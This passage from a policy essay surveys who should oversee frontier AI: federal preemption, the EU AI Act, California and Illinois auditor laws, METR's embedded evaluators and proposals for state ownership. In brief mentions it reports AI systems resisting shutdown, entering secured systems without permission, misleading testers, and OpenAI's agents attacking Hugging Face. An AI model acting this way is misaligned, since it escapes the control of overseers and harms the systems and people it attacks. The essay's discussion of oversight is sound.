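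Pressure on states has sometimes worked anyway. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that no court had yet ruled.

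The June discussion draft proposed to preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying this would turn the floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress against it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

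The bill that followed in July has narrower preemption with no expiry date. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Preemption has changed so often that even participants mix up the versions. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia complained in December, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That objection applies to the June draft, not to the July bill, which would bind states unless Congress changed the law.

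The bill would in effect take the power to write these rules from state legislatures, but states would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive developers' reports, and could sue over violations unless the federal government sued first.

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. After the election, on 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The rewrite would also expand incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without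 him.

A federal floor reverses the bargain that OpenAI had in mind, because developers would take on federal duties and still have to follow the strictest state's law. It also leaves open who decides which law is more protective. Deadlines for incident reports are easy to compare, but disputes over a state law that covers more companies and demands less of each would probably go to court.

Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, overriding a veto would require votes from 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. At the December debate that Keith covered, none of the three speakers expected a comprehensive law within a year. States may move sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general posts in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so more officials are likely to want the enforcement role that the FRONTIER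 Act offers.

Some members of Congress want stricter rules than the FRONTIER Act's. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, developers may proceed unless an official finds an emergency. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders-Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Current models already do some of this, so which models the bill would cover depends largely on whether a model has to meet every criterion or only a few.

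Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to switch off their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

### The European Union's powers

The EU already has a regulator with binding power. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

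The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The Commission can change this number and can also designate models below it, so it has more freedom to adapt as the technology changes than the Under Secretary would.

The European Commission has the most power over the release of AI models. It can restrict a model without showing that a catastrophe is imminent, but only within the EU market. It mostly cannot control training, because the legal duties apply to models that companies put on that market. A developer could respond to a dispute by keeping its model out of Europe.

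The Act sets broad duties, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from around a thousand participants, and held separate workshops with the model developers. The drafters needed the developers' knowledge to write workable rules, and consulting them gave the developers influence over what counts as compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. By early December, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how firmly it will use them against a large American company.

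### Slow rules and protected incumbents

The usual objection to all these schemes is that the rules will arrive late and then protect the companies that helped to write them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have a reasonable answer to the second point. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin stresses that the bill covers a handful of companies and spares start-ups. A firm with less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need no framework, yearly audit or registration, even if it trained a frontier model. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, liked much of the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which is some evidence that audits would not mainly keep competitors out. The objection about protecting companies is stronger against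 preemption, because the savings from a single rulebook go mostly to companies that already operate everywhere.

The sponsors have a weaker answer to concerns about delay. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, and the first safety frameworks and audits would be due a year after the bill became law. Licensed verifiers would start later still, because very large developers would have up to a year to hire one after the first suitable licence was issued. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, which is unlikely, some of these checks might not begin until mid-2028.

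Supporters can reply that the emergency power has no such waiting period. It depends on the danger a model presents and needs no approved test, so it can't go out of date in the same way. But the channel for incident reports could take six months to set up. Until then, the Secretary could shut down any frontier model in the country but would depend on its developer or the newspapers to learn that something was wrong.

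## The view that supervised private verifiers should do the checking

An official who can stop a model still needs someone to find out whether it is dangerous. Some people want independent verifiers to do this. These are private bodies that check a developer's safety claims under rules that government sets or supervises. Amodei proposed a version of this in his June essay. According to The Decoder, he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model whose risk it found unacceptable.

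### The case for private verifiers

The main argument for private verifiers is that they can hire experts more easily than governments can. Testing a frontier model takes people who know how developers train such models and how a model can mislead its testers. Few people have these skills, and developers can pay them far more than a government department can. A private verifier sets its own salaries and can hire someone in weeks. It may also attract researchers who don't want to work for a developer or the state.

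Supporters also like that elected governments would decide how much risk the public should bear, a political question they have the best claim to answer. Verifiers would then check whether a given model stays within that limit. This is mostly a technical question, and several verifiers can try different ways of answering it. They can drop a test that no longer works without waiting for an agency to rewrite a regulation, which partly answers the complaint that rules for AI go out of date before they take effect. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

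The argument from expertise is limited because private verifiers recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else. Moving the work out of the civil service avoids its pay scales but doesn't enlarge that pool.

### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea most fully in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argued that regulation had to be "as smart as the AI systems" it covers, and that a market could attract the necessary money and talent. Their scheme has four steps.

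1. The government decides what outcomes regulation must achieve. It might decide, for example, that no model may give an amateur serious help with making a pathogen.
2. It licenses private regulators, which must show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one. The regulators compete for customers, and each works out its own detailed rules and tests.
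4. The government monitors the results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of a regulator that doesn't achieve the outcomes.

In self-regulation, by contrast, the company sets its own goals. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would also do more than ordinary auditors, since they would write many of the rules their customers must follow.

The scheme depends heavily on the fourth step. A developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one, and the threat of losing a licence is meant to make leniency unprofitable for the regulator. That works well if the government can measure outcomes, as it can with self-driving car accidents. It works much less well for catastrophes that have never happened, because careless and careful regulators will have the same clean record until something goes wrong. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which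 takes the expertise it wanted them to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their model won't suit all circumstances, though they still want governments to adopt it quickly.

### California's two laws

California has come closest to building such a market, but its version lacks some essential parts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The table is based on the final text of the two laws, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

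| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the verifier | The developer, if it wants one | The company seeking the audit |
| Who pays | The developer may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result | The audited company may pay reasonable compensation |
| Who licenses | The agency designates verifiers, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The agency registers auditors; from 1 January 2029 nobody else may sell or conduct these audits |
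| Who removes | The agency, under procedures it has yet to write | The agency, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem |
| Access to the developer | No legal right | No legal right, but the auditor must report gaps in its access |
| After a failed check | No automatic consequence | The company gets a report that lists the deficiencies, with suggested fixes where appropriate |

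SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire verifiers, and it sets no outcomes for verifiers to enforce. The agency must write criteria for choosing verifiers, with help from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore help decide who is fit to check them, which is hard to avoid because they employ so many of the people who understand the subject. The law also lists reasons for removing a verifier, including conflicts of interest, false statements, weak cybersecurity and doubts about its competence. The list doesn't include how the models a verifier approved have performed since, which Hadfield and Clark would treat as central.

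The nonprofit Fathom was the source of the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Earlier drafts were stronger than the final law. The amendments collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three-year terms, and that these bodies could have certified a model and later decertified it. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped all of these provisions. The presumption would have protected developers generously, but it was also their main reason to volunteer. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant to such a case but not as conclusive.

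AB 1405 is stricter about the auditors themselves. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who had a major role in the audited activity at the company within the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not look for a job at a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final version doesn't, so an auditor could join the company the day after signing a report. The agency can add stricter standards.

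The audit report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the auditor to publish it or send the agency a copy. The agency can get the information it needs when it investigates a reported violation, but it will depend mostly on complaints to discover a bad auditor. The law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct. Running the registry could also be expensive. In August 2025, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

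### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that this duty and the duty to have a safety framework both start on 1 January 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. The law's disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override the audit duty.

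The developer appoints its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Late amendments, some of which addressed concerns from Anthropic, clarified who is qualified to conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers therefore seem to have expected auditors to see confidential material.

The audit tests whether a developer did what the law and its own published safety framework require. Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. The audit improves on self-reporting, but a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

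The fines pose little threat to a developer that fails. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can seek them. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A damaging audit could still hurt a company's reputation with customers or its defense in a lawsuit over a later accident.

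### Evaluators who work inside the company

A yearly audit may come too late when a developer releases several models a year and uses others only internally. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff, could notice problems sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company accept such evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and the methods used to train them. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment as permanent.

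On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had taken up these positions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't see customer data, legally privileged material or some details of how the company designs its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps the team's work from colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

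METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of Anthropic evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Those in the middle tier can publish without permission but have less access, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

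These terms are far better than the ones METR's researchers worked under when they tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that they did that work under confidentiality agreements, had no right to disclose their findings to outsiders, and didn't regard it as meaningful oversight. By May 2026, METR had published a critical review of the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it relied on a survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. The review is encouraging evidence of independence, because METR depends on Anthropic for access.

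However, the evaluators' announced powers are only to inspect and publish, so Anthropic can go ahead with a training run or a release over their objections. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners report to a regulator that can give the bank orders. METR can only publicize its findings, though that may be effective against a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

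A team of six is also very small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed. He calls the arrangement a pilot. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls it "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for". Krell is probably right that the team can't vouch for the whole company, but it could still investigate a few important questions thoroughly.

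Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match the commitment, in a post quoted by Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. A month later, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described this as a promise. OpenAI also agreed to hire an external auditor under the White House Accord, but that would not necessarily fulfil the promise, because the Accord doesn't require employee-like access. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among the five elements he wants in federal legislation, alongside separate requirements for testing and auditing.

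### Who gains influence

In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the legislature makes the most important decision, which is how safe the models must be. So far the states have mostly left that decision to others. California asked an agency to write criteria for verifiers, and Illinois relies largely on frameworks written by the developers. The agency decides who may do the checking, but it learns about the models only through the verifiers, and in California it won't routinely receive their audit reports.

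Verifiers would have no formal authority over a model, but they would gain a good deal of real authority, because an official who has to decide quickly will probably accept their reading of the evidence. This would give researchers outside the companies more regular influence than warnings and resignations do. Their influence would be more secure if the law gave them a right of access.

Developers would keep all six decision rights unless an agency with its own power to block models acted on the verifiers' findings. They would lose their near-monopoly on knowledge about their models, but they would still choose and pay the people who check them.

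### The case for public inspectors

Others think the state should carry out the most sensitive checks itself. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine regulatory regimes for high-risk industries to work out who should evaluate advanced AI. They considered the danger of the technology, the sensitivity of the information an evaluator needs, and the cost of verifying a developer's claims. They favoured public bodies on all three grounds for safety-critical tests, especially tests that examine some or all of a model's internal workings and not just its answers. They left much of the remaining work to a private market under public oversight.

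Anthropic's arrangement with METR supports their point about sensitive information. The company holds back design details because METR might work for a competitor, but a government inspector would have no such clients. An inspector with a security clearance could also test a model against classified knowledge about weapons, which most private verifiers can't see. But a company that worries about how officials might use its models could have good reason to prefer METR.

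Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for public inspection on this scale, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. Supporters of private verifiers doubt that governments could recruit so many specialists in time. But a government that relies on private verifiers also needs some experts, at least to recognise a bad verifier. California's agency will be able to investigate an auditor after a complaint, but neither of the new laws lets it examine a model, so it couldn't repeat a test whose result it doubted.

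## The view that the state should lead or own frontier development

A government that ran frontier development itself would employ the people who build the models, so it would depend less on outside experts to tell it what the models can do. Some supporters want this because they think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will be a weapon that the state must control and keep secret. Others think AI should be a public service, open to everyone and free of pressure from investors.

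### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he called this mainly a description of what officials would do, whether or not anyone liked it. But he also defended it. He argued that if a lead of a few months could decide a war, no government would leave the technology to a start-up. He also argued that a start-up couldn't protect the model weights from Chinese spies, because that would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and physically guarded data centres. He thought this security argument was almost enough by itself to justify a government project.

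He also objected to a chief executive holding such a weapon. Courts, laws and elections have restrained the armed forces for centuries, he wrote, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He expected ordinary regulation to be too slow for a period when AI systems speed up AI research and leaders must make grave decisions every week on ambiguous evidence.

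Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the developers, the cloud providers and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than literal nationalization. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought Washington would become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and that the Project would be under way by 2028 at the latest.

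In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones were off course. The developers hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls. These findings are provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028.

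Events since May have fit the forecast poorly. Aschenbrenner thought a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, would help push Washington towards the Project. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to that in July when they attacked Hugging Face, and the administration responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. He was right that national security officials would become deeply involved, but so far they have left training to private companies.

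*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's research into how such a project might work, supports his point about espionage. It claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Even if that is right, moving the work into government wouldn't necessarily stop the leaks. Soviet spies inside the government-run Manhattan Project passed on details of the atomic bomb's design.

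### Failed companies as public laboratories

Schneier and Sanders argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose most of their value within months, and compete with similar models that other developers give away. If investors lose patience and OpenAI or Anthropic collapses, they propose that the government take the company over and split it in two. A national laboratory under Congress would develop the models, and public utilities, some of them local or regional, would run the computers and charge regulated prices.

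Schneier and Sanders think public models could be more open, carry no paid promotion and be trained only on licensed data. The government could also limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit, instead of paying for several companies to duplicate each other's work. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

The collapse hasn't happened. In *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, a column hostile to Anthropic, Day (2026) says the company priced its first public share sale at $81.3 billion in November, the largest on record. Day also puts its spending promises at about $900 billion, so a loss of confidence could still be dangerous. But if free models are nearly as good, the public would lose less from a bankruptcy than Schneier and Sanders suggest. They would probably reply that the staff are the valuable part, because they keep producing new ideas.

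Other writers want the state to step in without waiting for a bankruptcy. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim cites the precedent of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company that Congress created after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories.

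The two cases for state leadership conflict over who should have access to model weights. Aschenbrenner wants as few people as possible to have access, while Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be open. A state laboratory would have to choose between these approaches, at least for its strongest model.

### What a private owner leaves out

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) give a more general argument for public ownership, which they developed for prisons. No contract can specify everything a government wants. A contract can require 120 hours of training for a new guard, but it can't specify good judgement in a fight. Whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open.

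In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Improvements are worth *β(i)* after subtracting the cost of providing them. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the manager stops when one more unit would bring in less than 1. A prime mark means the gain or harm from one more unit of effort.

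| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2) (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

A private owner can cut costs without permission, and so ignores the harm to quality. The owner must negotiate with the government to earn anything from an improvement, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change and shares the gains from both. The manager's share is smaller still if the government can use the manager's ideas without the manager. The symbol λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the gains that depends on that particular person.

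Suppose a developer could save $10 million by shortening its tests, but the added risk would cost the public $9 million. Society would gain $1 million. A private owner would gain the full $10 million and so would work hard to find such savings, while a public manager would gain at most $500,000. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm never exceeds the saving. In frontier AI, the harm could be many times larger than the saving, which strengthens the case for public ownership because an honest official would refuse the change.

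In the model, public ownership is clearly better when two conditions hold. The harm from cutting costs must nearly cancel the savings, and either improvements must matter little or public employees must have almost as much reason as private owners to make them. Private ownership is clearly better if cutting costs does little harm, and it is also better if there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. On these grounds Hart and colleagues lean towards public prisons. They also lean towards private weapons makers, because a government can specify what a weapon must do and badly needs new designs.

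### Safety work and innovation

The model also covers regulation, which Hart and colleagues treat as another kind of incomplete contract, so the case for a public owner depends on how fully a law can specify safety. A statute can set a deadline for incident reports or require guards on a data centre, but it can hardly specify how hard testers should look for a problem or how long a company should wait when results are ambiguous. Customers won't correct these omissions, because they can't see them and most of the harm may fall on other people. Routine testing and monitoring therefore fit the conditions for public ownership fairly well.

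Research into new safety methods fits less well. Nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than its developers, so improvements would be extremely valuable, and weak incentives to find them would be a serious problem. The scarcity of good researchers helps, because if only a few people can do the work, λ is close to 1, and a public employee could in theory bargain almost as well as a private owner. But Schneier and Sanders would pay these researchers on civil-service scales, which would rule out most of that bargaining. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* also disputes the role of λ, and attributes weak public incentives to managers' lack of control and governments' readiness to cover losses. If that is right, the scarcity of researchers wouldn't do much to strengthen their incentives.

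For ordinary innovation, the model supports private ownership, because customers can tell whether an AI system writes working code and can switch to a rival if it doesn't. A public owner would probably innovate more slowly, though people who think AI is improving too fast may see that as an advantage.

Military uses are a different case because, as Hart and colleagues observe, a private owner of nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency and demand a huge payment. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of disloyalty, but it could not act against a contractor until the contractor broke the contract, which might be too late. This concern resembles Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives, but it supports state control of military systems and has little bearing on chatbots.

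All of this assumes that politicians act in the public interest. Hart and colleagues find that the case for public provision is stronger when officials award contracts corruptly and weaker when politicians use public jobs to reward supporters. They say much less about rulers who would turn a powerful technology against their own citizens, which is the main concern of people who want independent checks on the state.

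### Legal routes in the United States

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. The Pentagon threatened to use it in its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The act works best for products that already exist. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard doubts that it clearly covers a model the company has never made, because officials can describe a ventilator precisely but not the behaviour they want from a retrained model. jhallard, who worked at a frontier developer, claims no legal expertise, but the practical difficulty is real. The act also doesn't allow the government to take over a company. The 1950 version allowed it to requisition some property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

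A government can also buy shares. In 2025 the US government acquired about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 5 June 2026 Trump proposed something similar for AI developers. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund while Anthropic stayed out. In a later interview with TIME, Trump said "I might" when asked again about such investments.

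These plans mostly aim to share wealth. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, describes Altman's version, in which six companies would each give the government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. Senator Sanders would go further with a 50% tax on AI companies' shares. With a 5% stake, the government couldn't stop a company from releasing a model, and it would lose money if a regulator did. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies may want a state investor as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses.

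The legal basis for such deals is also disputed. *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the administration's dealmaking legally dubious. It counts 41 companies in which the administration has acquired or sought a stake, though 22 of the deals had only been announced. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would give the Pentagon explicit authority to buy shares in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but not in AI developers.

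Some reformers prefer a golden share, which lets a government veto certain decisions no matter how little of the company it owns. Kim mentions proposals for a golden share that would apply when public safety is at risk. This would give the government much more direct control over model releases than ordinary shares would.

Buying a whole developer would be expensive. OpenAI has been seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, seven times the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress manages. The price would be much lower after the collapse Schneier and Sanders have in mind.

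If the owners refused to sell, the government could take the company, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. Courts usually measure this by market value, so seizing the company would avoid the need for consent but wouldn't save much money. Taking only the model weights would probably require payment too, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the amendment.

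A president also needs legal authority to seize private property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the order, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. The government had not used the requisition procedure then in the Defense Production Act because it thought the process would be too slow for the crisis. A president who seized an AI developer without a new law would face much the same objection.

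Congress could pass such a law, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn at least raises the possibility, referring to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Writing in The Cairo Review, Triolo takes this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy. After *Youngstown*, a president would need explicit authorization from Congress, and a phrase in a draft bill gives no official any power.

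### Staff, money and the race

A government can acquire a company's computers and files but can't make its researchers stay, or work hard if they do. In jhallard's imagined scenario, the government forces a developer to remove a model's refusals. Employees work fewer late nights, and then three or four senior researchers resign. Political risk makes investors harder to find, so the government guarantees the company's debts and gets board seats in return. By then customers are leaving, and the government controls a company that has fallen behind the frontier.

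The scenario is invented, and every step in it goes badly. Still, many of the most important researchers are already rich, and California law lets them move freely between employers. Meta hired leading researchers with enormous pay packages and, at the time jhallard wrote, had not caught up with the best American developers. Aschenbrenner proposes to keep researchers partly by restricting their freedom to leave and partly by appealing to duty. The appeal to duty might work in a war, but it would be less persuasive to the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), want to stop training new frontier models altogether.

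The problem may also diminish as AI does more of the research. jhallard argues that a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives and largely automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government that waits might therefore gain control much more easily.

A government that only wants a model for its own use can avoid most of this by running a copy. Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that open weights give a state secure control because no supplier can withdraw them or change the terms. The advantage is temporary if frontier models keep improving. jhallard estimates that a model obtained this way would fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter.

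Funding is another difficulty. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of national income at their peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Anthropic's reported commitments alone would cover nine years at that rate. Aschenbrenner replies that Congress provided more than a tenth of national income for Covid relief once the danger was obvious, and his proposed joint venture would keep private investors involved. Schneier and Sanders propose spending less by ending duplicate training runs. Spending less is reasonable for a public service, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants to stay ahead of China.

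Finally, a state project might speed up the international race. Triolo argues that the more Washington treats AI as a strategic asset to deny to China, the more Beijing will see American developers as part of a national-security project and draw its own companies closer to the state. A rival that feared defeat might also try to sabotage the project.

Aschenbrenner would answer that the companies are already racing. A single project could use part of its lead to work on safety, and the government could offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they stopped trying to build it themselves. Whether a government would do this depends on who is in charge. In late 2026 the leading developers were asking for binding limits, while Trump refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Under him, a state project would probably be less cautious than the companies say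 they want to be.

### What companies and managers would still decide

The legal forms of state leadership would leave very different decisions in private hands.

| Form | What the state would decide | What companies or managers would still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Which orders come first, and perhaps the terms of its own use | Training, internal use, public release, custody and shutdown |
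| Stake of 5% to 10% without a board seat | None of the six decisions | All six |
| Golden share with a safety veto | Whether to block a release, or a training run if the terms cover it | What to build and when to propose a release |
| The government's own copy of open weights | Use, custody and shutdown of that copy | Training and release of the next model |
| Aschenbrenner's joint venture | Training, release, military use, custody and shutdown | Research methods, and civilian products once the emergency has passed |
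| National laboratories and public utilities | All six, through Congress and public managers | Day-to-day research for laboratory managers; all six for any remaining private developers over their own models |
| Seizure | All six | Whatever officials leave to the existing managers |

The rows for the joint venture and the laboratories are partly guesswork, because neither proposal gives much detail. Aschenbrenner admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how a Project would be organised, and he wasn't confident that the government would run it competently.

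A government that seizes companies can still leave much of their operation to the existing managers. When Sawyer took over the steel mills in 1952, he asked the companies' presidents to stay on and operate them for the United States under his direction. The same people went on running the mills during the few weeks that the government had formal authority.

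## The view that state power over AI needs independent checks

Sawyer asked the steel companies' presidents to stay because he couldn't run the mills without them. Governments have always depended on other people's cooperation, even when they abuse their power. People who hold the fifth view fear that AI will end this dependence. They want courts, legislators, rival developers or other outsiders to be able to stop a government from misusing frontier AI, whoever owns the companies that make it.

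### What AI could take away

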